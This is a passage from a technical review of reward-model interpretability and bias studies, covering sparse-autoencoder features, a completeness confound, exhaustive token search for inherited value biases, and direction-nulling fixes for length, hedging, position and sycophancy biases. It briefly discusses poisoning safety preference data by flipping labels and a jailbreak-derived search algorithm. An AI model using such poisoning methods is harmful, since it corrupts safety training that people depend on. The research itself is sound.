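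They take this as proof that the features are causally controllable. But as with Nadaf's concept slopes, the change in score follows from the formula, whatever the feature represents. The experiment only adds information about where the feature is active. The feature seems to be active in many good answers to safety prompts and in few other texts, at least on data that wasn't used to choose it.

This is hard to judge because the comparison group combines dispreferred answers to safety prompts with all answers to other prompts, which could hide a shift in the scores of the dispreferred safety answers. That shift matters because if preferred and dispreferred answers to the same prompt both gain 0.5 points, the model's preference between them stays the same. Reporting the two kinds of safety answer separately, along with the change in accuracy, would show whether the model's preferences changed.

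### An exact sum with uncertain labels

SARM's formula explains a score only as well as people understand the features in it. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o texts that activated each feature and asked for a description. Feature 60427 was labeled "ethical considerations" and has a positive weight. One of its three sample texts warns about requests for sensitive information, another proposes a discussion of equality and respect, and the third is "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." If the feature responds mainly to courteous closing remarks, a user who reads the label will think SARM is rewarding ethics when it is rewarding politeness, even though the formula's arithmetic is correct.

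Feature 58353, labelled "calculations and programming", has the same problem. Two of its three samples end with a boxed final answer, the usual format for mathematics problems, and the third is a sentence about reusable code. That sentence is also a sample for feature 5500, labelled "general advice". The feature for derogatory language was active on a mild joke about tourists in a bar and on advice to live frugally under an alias.

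SAFER's labels can conflict with the sign of the feature. Its top-ranked feature, 1472, has an s of +0.59, so it is more active in preferred answers, yet GPT-4o describes it as content that engages in or promotes harmful material. The feature might be active whenever a text mentions harm, including in a refusal that names what it refuses. GPT-4o's rating scale would not reveal this, because both unsafe content and refusals get the top mark. The reverse conflict occurs in feature 11702, which has a negative s but a description about avoiding harm and promoting respect.

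Shi and colleagues checked GPT-4o's ratings against human ones for 500 randomly chosen features. More than 80% of the ratings matched exactly, and none differed by more than two points. Because the people and GPT-4o saw the same sample texts, their agreement shows that they read those samples the same way, but not that a feature means the same thing in other texts.

A further difficulty with SARM is that the second training stage changes the layers below the frozen encoder. The SAE learned its dictionary from the original language model's hidden states, and preference training can move those states to wherever they produce the best scores. Zhang and colleagues label the features after this stage, so the labels refer to the final model. It is less certain that each feature still represents a single property, since the second stage includes no reconstruction test. They acknowledge that some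 features have unclear meanings and that unsupervised training cannot guarantee a match with human concepts.

A feature's label is best treated as a prediction to test. A researcher who thinks a feature represents ethical content can write some new answers with ethical content but no courteous closing, and others with a courteous closing but no ethical content, then see which ones activate it. The hand-written completions for the GPT-J model tested whole scores this way. The same method would work for a single term in SARM's sum, although up to 192 terms contribute to each score and many may need checking. It would not show how the lower half of the network computes a feature's activation.

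### When a reward signal tracks completeness

SAFER and SARM look for important features by comparing better answers with worse ones. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, show how such a comparison can mislead. They took answers that a language model had produced during reinforcement learning, each with a reward between −1 and 3, and used 1,000 that scored at least 2 as examples of good reasoning and 1,000 that scored at most 0.5 as examples of bad reasoning. The activations came from layer 22 of Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary language model, so the results concern the method more than reward models.

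Nagilla and colleagues trained an SAE with 16,384 features on these answers and used the silhouette score to measure how well the features separated the two groups. The score is near 1 for tight, distant clusters and near 0 for overlapping ones. With all the features, it was 0.005. It rose to 0.79 after the researchers kept only the features that individually distinguished the groups and projected them into a few dimensions.

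The value of 0.79 does not by itself show that the features represent good reasoning. Choosing features because they separate two groups and then measuring the separation on the same answers tends to give a high value. The groups also differed in ways that have little to do with reasoning. The good answers had a median length of 1,211 words, against 453 for the bad ones. They also more often contained a boxed final answer (99% against 69%) and closed the block of reasoning (100% against 83%).

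Nagilla and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the text alone to measure how well such differences separate good answers from bad ones. They report the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random good answer above a random bad one, where 0.5 is chance.

| Information given to the classifier | AUC |
|---|---|
| Words and short phrases | 0.84 ± 0.03 |
| The same, without digits | 0.85 ± 0.02 |
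| The same, without answer and formatting cues | 0.83 ± 0.03 |
| Length, closed reasoning block and boxed answer only | 0.70 ± 0.20 |
| Length only | 0.60 |

A classifier that counts words and phrases can therefore tell the groups apart fairly well without using the network's activations, with an AUC of 0.75 on new answers. Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the separation mostly reflects solution completeness, meaning whether the model finished its answer in the expected form.

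The table supports a slightly weaker conclusion. Removing the formatting cues hardly lowered the classifier's accuracy, so the remaining words must also distinguish the groups, perhaps because some kinds of problem were harder than others. The result for the three structural cues has a spread of 0.20, so it is compatible with anything from near chance to better than the full text. The controls do show that surface properties alone can largely separate the answers. Linking the selected features specifically to completeness would require testing whether they still separate good from bad answers of similar length that all end in a box.

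Nagilla and colleagues also applied an SAE that other researchers had trained on general text from the same language model. Its features did not separate the two groups, with a silhouette score of 0.012 for all features and 0.02 for the 50 that differed most between the groups. They attribute the original 0.79 to fitting the particular answers used in training. Their own SAE was trained for only 500 steps of 16 examples, so it saw 8,000 examples for a dictionary of 16,384 features. Training an SAE the same way on unfiltered answers would show whether selecting by reward made any difference, but they leave this to future work.

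The same confound could affect features in reward models. SARM's feature for calculations was active on boxed answers, one of the cues that distinguished good from bad answers here. In SAFER's data, many preferred answers begin with a stock refusal such as "I cannot provide", so a feature that detects those words would rank high without representing danger. A simple baseline for SAFER would use a keyword search to find pairs in which only the preferred answer contains a stock refusal, then swap their labels. If this damages safety as much as SAFER's selection did, the poisoning results can be explained without features that represent more than the wording of refusals.

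## Scoring every one-token answer

In exhaustive token search, researchers give a reward model a question about values, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They score every token in the model's vocabulary as the whole answer, then rank the tokens by score. They call the tokens at the top optimal and those at the bottom pessimal. The tokens need no labels, unlike SAE features, which mean little until someone labels them and can be labelled wrongly. A group led by Brian Christian introduced the method in 2025. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) then used it in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* to study how much of a reward model's preferences comes from the language model it is built on.

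The ranking covers every one-token answer, so if "LOVE" comes first, no other one-token answer scores higher. A test on chosen or sampled answers can miss the extreme cases. Ranking every token takes a lot of computation because the network must run once for each one, and Gemma, Google's family of open language models, has a vocabulary of more than 200,000 tokens. There are more than 40 billion possible two-token answers, so an exhaustive search has to be limited to one-token answers.

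The method needs only the scores and no activations, so it also suits ArmoRM, whose head the reward lens could only approximate.

### Ten models and three questions

The 2025 study covered ten open reward models, including Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 and ArmoRM. The models have 2 to 27 billion parameters, and six are built on Llama 3 models and four on Gemma 2. The researchers asked each model for the greatest, the best and the worst thing ever. They mostly compared the tokens' ranks because the models' scoring scales differ widely. The average token score was −30.4 in one model and 16.6 in another.

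The models disagreed considerably. A Gemma-based model with 2 billion parameters gave its highest score, 4.56, to "LOVE", while a Llama-based model with 3 billion parameters from the same developer gave its highest, 3.36, to "freedom". The Gemma-based model scored slurs and words for violent crimes lowest, and the Llama-based one gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of computer code. The researchers saw traces of harmlessness training in the Gemma-based model's ranking and helpfulness training in the Llama-based model's. But Christian and colleagues later noted that both models had learned from the same preference data, so different training objectives are unlikely to explain the disagreement.

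EloEverything, a website where volunteers choose between pairs of things, people and concepts, provided a human ranking to compare with the models' rankings. It covered about 7,500 items and was based on 1.8 million choices. The average Kendall's tau was 0.55 between two reward models and 0.29 between a reward model and the volunteers. Two models therefore put a random pair of items in the same order about 78% of the time, and a model agreed with the volunteers about 65% of the time. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, and another ranked "Sports bra" first. The volunteers ranked "Universe" first, while the models ranked it 320th on average. The volunteers also saw pictures and were not a representative sample, so some of the disagreement is weak evidence about the reward models.

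The second finding is that most of the models were more sensitive to differences among good answers than among bad ones. In all ten models, most tokens scored low and a few scored far above the rest, which is unsurprising because most of a vocabulary consists of word fragments, code and words that don't answer the question. More informative evidence comes from a list of words that experts had rated from −5 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). On the "greatest" question, scores rose more steeply with the rating among positive words than among negative ones in eight of the ten models. The models also agreed better with the volunteers on their 100 favourite items (tau 0.19) than on their 100 least favourite (0.08), though both values are low. Most models ranked "The Holocaust", which the volunteers put last, well above the bottom.

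Third, the asymmetry depends on the question. When the question was about the worst thing ever, the models generally gave higher scores to negative words, and five of the ten now distinguished more sharply among negative words than among positive ones. The two rankings were not exact opposites, since code fragments scored low on both questions, while "depends" and "impossible" scored high on both.

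The researchers compare this with a human framing effect, in which people attend to the attractions when choosing between two holidays and to the drawbacks when deciding which to cancel. A simpler explanation for a reward model is that "sad" and "horrific" are both wrong answers to a question about the greatest thing, so the difference between them matters little there, but it does matter in a question about the worst. The researchers also worry that asking human raters only which answer is better, and never which is worse, leaves reward models insensitive to degrees of harm. They did not test this, which would require training models on both kinds of judgment.

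Fourth, frequent words tend to score higher than rare ones. Positive words are more common in English, so the researchers repeated the analysis controlling for sentiment. The table lists how many of the ten models showed each effect.

| Question | Steeper slope for words that fit the question | Frequent words score higher | Frequent words score higher, controlling for sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
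| Greatest thing ever | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Best thing ever | 9 | 10 | 2 |
| Worst thing ever | 5 | 7 | 8 |

The frequency effect survives the control for the worst thing but nearly disappears for the best thing, although the researchers describe it as surviving overall. They suspect the effect comes from the base language model, because its training rewards predicting common words.

### Names of identity groups

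Some of the lowest-scoring tokens on the "greatest" question were names for groups of people. "Blacks" scored −9.25 in the smaller Gemma-based model, close to the scores of the words for violent crimes, and "homosexuals" scored −11.31 in the Llama-based one, the second-lowest score. On the EloEverything items, the volunteers ranked "Black people" around 200th, but the models ranked it 6,591st on average.

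The researchers think preference data cause this. Annotators reject unsafe answers, which disproportionately mention groups that are often the target of abuse, so a reward model can learn to give low scores to a group's name as well as to the abuse. Hate speech detectors similarly flag harmless sentences because they contain a word such as "Muslim". The researchers call the effect in reward models linguistic erasure, since a language model trained on such scores could learn to avoid mentioning these groups.

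Results from a search for low-scoring short sequences in the smaller Gemma-based model also fit this account. "Jews" appeared among them for both questions, the greatest and the worst thing ever. If the model had learned a negative association with Jews, it should have scored the word highly as the worst thing ever. Low scores on both questions suggest that it penalises the word itself.

The explanation is still untested. Counting how often each group's name occurs in preferred and rejected answers, as other researchers did for web addresses, would show whether the data contain the imbalance. The name of any group is an odd answer to "What is the greatest thing ever?", so it would also be more informative to compare the scores of minority names with those of majority names, such as "blacks" with "whites".

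### Agency and communion

The contrast between "freedom" and "love" led Christian and colleagues to two categories from psychology: agency, the pursuit of individual goals (with words such as "success" and "ability"), and communion, relationships with others (with words such as "family" and "friendship"). Psychologists had already compiled and validated a dictionary of words for each. Many entries are stems such as "achiev*", which Christian and colleagues completed by hand to get 963 words, 162 of them nouns.

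They scored the nouns in the same ten reward models with 54 prompts, half about the best thing and half about the worst. On the positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed on the negative prompts, as expected if the models value different things. The effects were medium-sized (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) lists this inherited orientation as a known bias of reward models.

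Both Gemma-based and Llama-based models favoured communion words over agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, but Gemma-based models did so more strongly. Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and 0 agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.67 and 2.33.

The 54 prompts are also less varied than their number suggests. They are two questions, each worded 27 ways by combining three adjectives, three endings ("ever", "of all time", "in the world") and three ways of asking for a single word. They show that the result doesn't depend on a particular phrasing, but they don't test whether Llama-based models would also favour agency in an answer about careers or raising children.

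A second dictionary, covering five moral foundations, gave mixed results. On positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked words for authority and fairness higher, while Gemma-based models ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care reversed on the negative prompts. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family ranked the words higher whether the question was about the best thing or the worst. This pattern looks more like a general preference for certain words than a difference in values.

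Differences in size and preference data also weaken the comparison between the two families. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion. Two kinds of evidence help to separate the effect of the base model from these differences: the behaviour of the language models before reward training, and new reward models trained under identical conditions.

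### The difference in the language models

Christian and colleagues first checked whether the language models themselves show the same pattern. They compared the probabilities that Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B assigned to 82 nouns found in both vocabularies. Llama ranked agency words higher on the positive prompts and Gemma ranked communion words higher, with the opposite result on the negative prompts. This held for the instruction-tuned versions, from which developers usually build reward models, and for the pretrained versions, which had learned only to predict text. The difference therefore arose before the reward models were trained on preference data.

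To look beyond a fixed list of nouns, Christian and colleagues treated the difference between two language models as a reward. The formula for a DPO model's implicit reward also works for two models with separate histories. Leaving out the scaling constant and a term that depends only on the prompt, the implicit reward of answer y on prompt x is

log π₂(y|x) − log π₁(y|x).

This is the reward that RLHF would have to use to turn model 1 into model 2. If model 1 is Gemma and model 2 is Llama, answers to which Llama assigns a higher probability than Gemma does have a positive reward.

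Suppose Gemma gives "Freedom" a probability of 0.02 and Llama gives it 0.30. The implicit reward is ln 0.30 − ln 0.02, or 2.71. If the probabilities of "Love" are 0.60 and 0.20, its reward is −1.10. These scores are what one would want, but the vocabulary also contains many thousands of tokens that both models would almost never give as an answer. If a code fragment has a probability of one in a trillion in Gemma and one in a hundred million in Llama, its reward is ln 10,000, or 9.21, which would rank it far above "Freedom".

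Christian and colleagues therefore multiply the difference by the average of the two probabilities:

½ (π₁ + π₂) · (log π₂ − log π₁).

| Token | Probability in Gemma | Probability in Llama | Implicit reward | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Freedom" | 0.02 | 0.30 | 2.71 | 0.43 |
| "Love" | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.10 | −0.44 |
| Code fragment | 0.000000000001 | 0.00000001 | 9.21 | 0.00000005 |

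The probabilities in this table are invented, but the real ranking looks much the same. Among the 85,517 tokens that the two small instruction-tuned models share, "Freedom" had the highest weighted score, at 0.50. Only the asterisks that mark bold type scored lower than "Love", at −0.39.

To test the weighting, Christian and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B to answer with one of ten words about authority, such as "duty" and "obedience", and compared eight formulas by how many of the ten words they ranked at the top. The weighted score found all ten when the prompt format matched the one used in training, but so did a version weighted only by the second model's probability. Christian and colleagues preferred the average because swapping the two models then exactly reverses the ranking. The test involved an extreme change in behaviour, so it is less clear how well the score detects subtle ones.

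Christian and colleagues then compared all instruction-tuned Llama 3 models from 1 to 70 billion parameters with the three sizes of Gemma 2. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 combinations, and the gap generally grew with the size of either model. Part of that growth could occur if larger models put more probability on their top answer, which leaves less for the alternatives even if their ranking stays the same. When they compared the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model with larger versions of Gemma, the score of "Freedom" rose from 0.50 to 1.29. Llama's probability for the word was the same each time, so Gemma's must have fallen.

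The two kinds of ranking also don't match exactly, because a reward model scores a token as a complete answer, while a language model's probability is for the first token of an answer that may continue. The tokens most characteristic of Llama include "Har", "Cur" and "Lib", which presumably begin "Harmony", "Curiosity" and "Liberty". Christian and colleagues count "Harmony" as a communion word, so the contrast between full answers may be less clear than "Freedom" and "Love" suggest.

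### How much preference data it takes

In the controlled experiments, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same preference data and training settings for each pair of models. They used a Skywork dataset of about 77,000 preference pairs and subsets of about 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from another dataset, Unified Feedback. They saved each model every 1,000 steps and scored the whole vocabulary each time.

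With the Skywork data, the gap between the two models was widest at the start and narrowed over the first four checkpoints. The ranks of agency and communion words then settled, and a gap remained for the rest of the run. The words that moved most were those the inheritance account predicts. The Gemma-based model raised agency words such as "choice" and lowered communion words such as "neighbors", and the Llama-based model did the reverse.

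The amount of data mattered, but its source had little effect. Christian and colleagues estimate that mitigating the difference between Llama and Gemma took about 100,000 pairs or more. This figure is rough, since it seems to depend on one run per setting and a single prompt. They also used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. Training all the weights might remove the difference with fewer pairs.

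More data did not always close the gap between reward models built on different base models. In an exploratory run, a reward model built on Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one. The gap between the Qwen-based and Llama-based models did not narrow during training on the Skywork data, and it remained after training on 106,000 pairs from Unified Feedback.

A large gap also remained between two reward models, one built on each base, that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. Both are GRMs, a type of reward model that keeps the base model's vocabulary matrix and adds a training term to preserve its ability to generate text. Such training could well protect inherited preferences. The two models that first suggested the contrast between "love" and "freedom" are also GRMs, so that example probably overstates the effect in ordinary reward models.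 The controlled runs are better evidence because they used the plain Bradley-Terry loss.

Similar results come from language models that have been through preference training. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave models short scenes, such as one where someone has to comment on a friend's bad cake. From the replies the models chose, they estimated how much weight each model puts on being informative and on being kind. They trained eight versions, one for each combination of two base models, two preference datasets and two training methods. The weights shifted most in the first quarter of training, and their final values seemed to depend more on the base model than on the dataset or the method. With only two base models, the study can't show how large the differences between base models usually are, but it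 found them with a different task and measure.

### From one token to a full answer

Language models in training write sentences and paragraphs, so the practical value of a one-token ranking depends on whether it predicts the scores of longer answers. The 2025 researchers first tried to test this with greedy coordinate gradient, an algorithm other researchers had designed to find prompts that defeat a language model's safety training. It starts from a meaningless string, uses the gradient of the score to suggest replacement tokens, and keeps those that help. Unlike exhaustive search, it needs access to the reward model's weights and does not guarantee the best result.

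Christian and colleagues applied the search to the smaller Gemma-based model. On the "greatest" question, the highest-scoring short sequences were "LIFE" and "LOVE" with asterisks for bold type, which scored 9.4 and 9.0. Longer searches, which dropped the request for one word, produced ungrammatical strings about authentic love or the lack of any universal best thing. They regard this as preliminary evidence that the one-token results extend to longer answers.

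The themes do carry over, but the scores suggest a limit. "LOVE" alone scored 4.6, and adding asterisks raised the score by about as much as the gap between "LOVE" and a word scoring near zero. If formatting affects a sequence of two or three tokens that much, a preference for love over freedom might have little effect on the score of a paragraph. A single token also can't have many of the properties that affect scores in practice, such as length or a particular language model's writing style, for which Fein and colleagues found a bias.

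Elle (2025) scored ready-made answers, which can be longer than one token, in *Reward Model Perspectives*. Elle gave seven reward models multiple-choice questions from opinion surveys, scored every option, and converted the scores into probabilities. Elle then compared these with real respondents' answers to find which groups each model resembled most. The models largely agreed on the order of the groups (average rank correlation 0.67) and came closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education. They showed no common pattern on sentences that test for stereotypes. This approach covers more questions than exhaustive search, but it can only find biases that the survey's options express. Elle did not compare reward models by base model, so the study does not show whether the difference between Llama and Gemma would appear in survey answers.

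A direct test would compare pairs of full answers to the same question, matched for length and format, with one stressing independence and the other relationships. If the reward models from the controlled runs scored these pairs differently depending on their base model, the one-token result would extend to ordinary text. A more demanding test would train the same language model against each reward model and count agency and communion words in its answers. Christian and colleagues write that the bias affects the behaviour of language models trained on these scores, but their evidence is the list of highest-scoring tokens, and they did not train a language model.

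Exhaustive search also doesn't show how a reward model comes to score one word above another, and Christian and colleagues call for work on the mechanism. The hidden state at the last token may still contain some information about the probability the base model assigned to the answer, and the reward head may use it. That would explain both the inherited preferences and the higher scores of frequent words. Researchers could look for a direction in the hidden state that predicts the base model's log probability, measure its cosine with w_r, and test whether removing the direction narrows the gap between Llama and Gemma.

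One-token answers also suit activation patching. "Love" and "Freedom" are single tokens in both vocabularies, so the two texts line up token for token. Patching activations from the run on one word into the run on the other, layer by layer, would show where each reward model begins to separate them.

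## Removing bias directions and bias neurons from reward models

A developer who finds that a reward model overrates long or confident answers can collect better preference data and retrain the model. Two studies from 2026 tried the cheaper repair of changing the trained model's activations while it scores an answer. Fein and colleagues removed a direction from the final hidden state, just before the reward head. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, fixed the activations of selected neurons throughout the network. Such repairs also test whether the chosen direction or neurons carry the bias. If they do, the repair should reduce that bias and leave the rest of the scoring intact.

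### Nulling a direction

Fein and colleagues start from two sets of answers that differ in the suspect property and in as little else as possible. For hedging, each answer in the positive set begins "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", and its partner in the negative set states the same answer directly. They run the reward model on both sets, record the final hidden state at the last token, and take the difference of the two means, scaled to length one:

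p = (mean h⁺ − mean h⁻) / |mean h⁺ − mean h⁻|.

With paired texts, this is the calculation behind Nadaf's concept directions. Nulling then subtracts from each new hidden state its component along p:

h_null = h − α (p · h) p.

Fein and colleagues use α = 1 in all but one experiment, which removes the state's entire component along p. To remove several directions at once, they first make the directions perpendicular to one another.

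Suppose that verbose answers have an average final state of (5, 6) and concise ones an average of (2, 2). The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives p = (0.6, 0.8). The reward direction w_r is (2, 1), and the constant is zero. A correct, concise answer with the state (4, 1) scores 9, while a wrong, verbose one with the state (5, 4) scores 14. Their components along p are 3.2 and 6.2. Nulling these components changes the states to (2.08, −1.56) and (1.28, −0.96). The correct answer now scores higher, at 2.6 against 1.6 for the wrong one.

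### The same edit in the reward head

If the head is linear, nulling the state just before it has the same effect as changing the head. Leaving out the constant, the score of the nulled state is

w_r · h_null = w_r · h − (p · h)(w_r · p) = [w_r − (w_r · p) p] · h.

The expression in brackets is a new weight vector, w_r′, which gives the same score when applied to the original state. In the example, w_r · p is 2, so w_r′ is (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). The two answers score 3.2 − 0.6 = 2.6 and 4 − 2.4 = 1.6, as before.

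Nadaf lists this edit, which subtracts a concept's component from w_r, among the experiments still to be done with reward-lens, and suggests agreement in Skywork v0.2 as a candidate. Fein and colleagues have already tested the idea on other models. A developer can store w_r′ in place of w_r, so scoring takes no extra compute. The edit is often small. For example, Nadaf measured a cosine of 0.323 between verbosity and w_r, so nulling verbosity would leave the weight vector with about 95% of its length.

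The equivalence also limits what nulling can do, because nulling subtracts the same multiple of each answer's component along p from its reward, whatever the prompt and whether or not the answer is correct.

After nulling, the two sets used to build the direction have exactly the same average score, because the difference between their means is a multiple of p and w_r′ is perpendicular to p. In the example, the average verbose answer scored 16 and the average concise one 6 before nulling, and both score 0.4 after it. A smaller average bias on new examples from the same template is therefore almost guaranteed, so more informative tests are whether correct answers still score higher than wrong ones and whether the correction carries over to other kinds of text.

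### Length, and a bias that changed sign

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models. Three are from the Skywork V2 series and were trained with the same procedure on different base models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 0.6B. The other two are a model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), also based on Llama 3.1 8B, and an older model from 2023 based on DeBERTa.

For the length test, they had a language model solve each problem in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 100 times. They kept one correct solution (171 words on average) and one incorrect solution (184 words) for each problem, then had the same language model write a longer version of the correct one (477 words). The table shows the percentage of problems on which each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

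| Reward model | Concise correct solution: before | After nulling | Verbose correct solution: before | After nulling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 45.8 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3 | 78.9 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 8B | 84.9 | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| Ai2, Llama 8B | 81.2 | 81.9 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | 75.2 | 75.3 | 67.7 | 69.8 |

DeBERTa has the familiar bias toward long answers. It does no better than chance when both solutions are short, and its 84% accuracy on verbose solutions is almost entirely due to their length, since nulling returns it to chance. The four newer models have the opposite bias, and their accuracy drops by 7.5 to 25 points when the correct solution is verbose. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect.

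Nulling recovers most of the loss in three of the newer models without lowering their accuracy on concise solutions by more than half a point. In the Llama-based Skywork model, the strongest of the five on RewardBench 2, the gain of 2.1 points is not statistically significant.

Some of the apparent penalty for length could be a penalty for poor writing. The rewriting prompt asked for a text two to three times as long with the same answer, and Fein and colleagues do not report rechecking the reasoning afterwards. Testing verbose incorrect solutions would help, because a reward model that penalizes padding should lower their scores too.

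The sign of the bias also depends on the data. On RewardBench 2, all five models tend to give longer answers higher scores. Nulling the GSM8K direction cuts DeBERTa's rank correlation between length and score from 0.61 to 0.07, but slightly raises the correlation in the newer models, for instance from 0.37 to 0.44 in the Ai2 model. Fein and colleagues interpret the increase as the expected result of correcting a model that penalises length. Longer answers may be better on many RewardBench 2 questions, so the correlation does not show whether the newer models penalise length there.

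### Hedged answers

Fein and colleagues tested how reward models score expressed uncertainty by putting the hedging phrase in front of answers from four question sets: a multiple-choice version of GSM8K, MMLU, PlausibleQA and BigBench. They argue that a good reward model should rank a direct correct answer first, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong one and a direct wrong one.

All five models penalised hedging heavily. Adding the phrase to the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points, with drops ranging from 9.4 points in DeBERTa to 30.6 in the small Qwen-based model. The Llama-based Skywork model scored the hedged version of a wrong answer above the unhedged version on only 0.7% of GSM8K questions. The Ai2 model was an exception on PlausibleQA, where it scored the hedged wrong answer higher 63% of the time.

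After nulling, the average loss of accuracy was between −3.6 and 1.8 points. The algebra predicts roughly this result, but not which questions would keep a preference for directness. On MMLU, the Llama-based Skywork model had preferred the direct form of the correct answer on 99.7% of the questions it could answer and 98.6% of those it got wrong. Nulling lowered these figures to 65.4% and 33.7%. With the general penalty gone, the remaining preference depends on whether the model can identify the correct answer. The same pattern appears in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set; the exceptions are the two larger Skywork models on GSM8K.

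Nulling also makes the models less reliable at preferring direct answers when directness is appropriate. After nulling, on questions they could answer, the models preferred the hedged form of the correct answer in roughly a quarter to nearly half of cases.

Fein and colleagues also attached the labels "low", "medium" and "high" confidence to correct answers and noted which label each model scored highest. They then correlated the top-scoring label with whether the model could pick out the correct answer. This is the experiment in which they varied α.

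| Reward model | Unmodified | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Ai2, Llama 8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |

Full nulling doubled the correlation in the larger Qwen-based model and cut it by more than half in the two Llama-based ones, where the confidence directions evidently carry useful information along with the bias. At α = 1.5, the edit reverses the sign of w_r's component along p, and the correlation disappears in nearly every model. A developer would need labelled data for each model to choose α.

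The hedging direction generalises beyond the one phrase used to build it, though the measured difference is small. Fein and colleagues collected 257 cases from RewardBench 2 in which nulling the direction changed which answer the reward model preferred, and asked GPT-5.1 to rate how much uncertainty each answer expressed, from 1 to 10. The newly preferred answers averaged 3.29 and the previously preferred ones 2.40.

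### Position

Language models used as judges often favour an option because of its position in a list, and Fein and colleagues found the same bias in scalar reward models. They moved the correct answer through positions A to D and measured the standard deviation of the resulting accuracies. On GSM8K, the standard deviation was 27.7 points for DeBERTa, which favoured the last option, and between 7.6 and 17.2 points for the newer models.

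Nulling lowered DeBERTa's figure to 4.3 but barely changed the Llama-based Skywork model's, from 7.6 to 7.7. When the options appeared in a sentence instead of a lettered list, the Skywork model was 24.3 points more accurate with the correct answer first than last, and nulling reduced the gap only to 19.1. For the newer models, nulling is at best a partial fix for position bias, although Fein and colleagues count it among the biases that a linear edit can fix.

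### Agreement with the user

In the sycophancy test, the user's question ends with a suggested answer. Fein and colleagues distinguish two cases. In the first, the user suggests a wrong answer to a question the reward model otherwise gets right, so agreeing is a fault. In the second, the user suggests the correct answer to a question the reward model otherwise gets wrong, so agreeing helps. They built a direction from answers that agree and disagree with the user, then nulled it. The figures below are unweighted averages of their results on the four question sets.

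| Reward model | Gives in to a wrong suggestion (%): before | After nulling | Accepts a correct suggestion (%): before | After nulling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 67.3 | 64.4 | 43.5 | 29.0 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 0.6B | 45.6 | 34.8 | 47.3 | 25.6 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 8B | 25.8 | 18.3 | 43.6 | 25.7 |
| Ai2, Llama 8B | 51.9 | 50.1 | 81.8 | 28.0 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | 29.3 | 24.5 | 39.2 | 26.5 |

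In every model, helpful agreement fell more than harmful agreement. In the Ai2 model, helpful agreement fell by 54 points and harmful agreement by less than 2 points. Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement is entangled with useful signals in the hidden state.

Part of this trade-off results from the test itself. If a reward model cannot determine the answer, it can favor the user's correct suggestion only because the user made it. Any edit that stops the model from rewarding agreement will also remove that benefit. The harmful agreement that remains, which is still 50% in the Ai2 model, is stronger evidence against a linear fix.

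Some of the answer changes that look like deference to the user may have another cause. The Llama-based Skywork model switched away from a correct answer about 11% of the time even when the user suggested that same answer. Adding a neutral sentence to the question would show how often a change in wording alone alters the choice.

These results differ from those of Nadaf's two-pair probe, in which Skywork v0.2 strongly penalised sycophancy. Fein and colleagues tested its successors, the V2 series, and the tests may also measure different behaviour, since a model can penalise flattery and still give in on a question of fact. For the V2 models, Fein and colleagues' evidence is much stronger because it comes from thousands of questions. It also suggests that removing the agreement direction from Skywork v0.2, as Nadaf proposes, could reduce helpful agreement more than harmful agreement.

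### The style of particular language models

A reward model might also give higher scores to text that resembles a particular language model's output. To test this, Fein and colleagues took 4,800 answers written by 24 language models and calculated how probable each answer was, per byte of text, under each of ten language models. They subtracted from each value the median for the other nine models, to measure how typical the answer was of one model compared with the rest. They then correlated this measure with the reward scores.

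The average correlation was weak, between 0.08 and 0.12 in absolute value, but all five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. A simple preference for text typical of the reward model's own base does not explain this pattern. The Llama-based Skywork model did give higher scores to text typical of Llama 3.1 8B (0.19), but the corresponding correlations for the larger and smaller Qwen-based models with their own bases were only 0.06 and −0.05.

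Answers typical of Qwen2.5-7B could also be better answers. Another problem is that the correlations pool answers to different prompts, while Bradley-Terry training constrains only the score differences between answers to the same prompt. Each prompt in the data has a preferred and a rejected answer, so comparing the two answers' difference in style with their difference in score would avoid the pooling problem.

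### How firm is the split?

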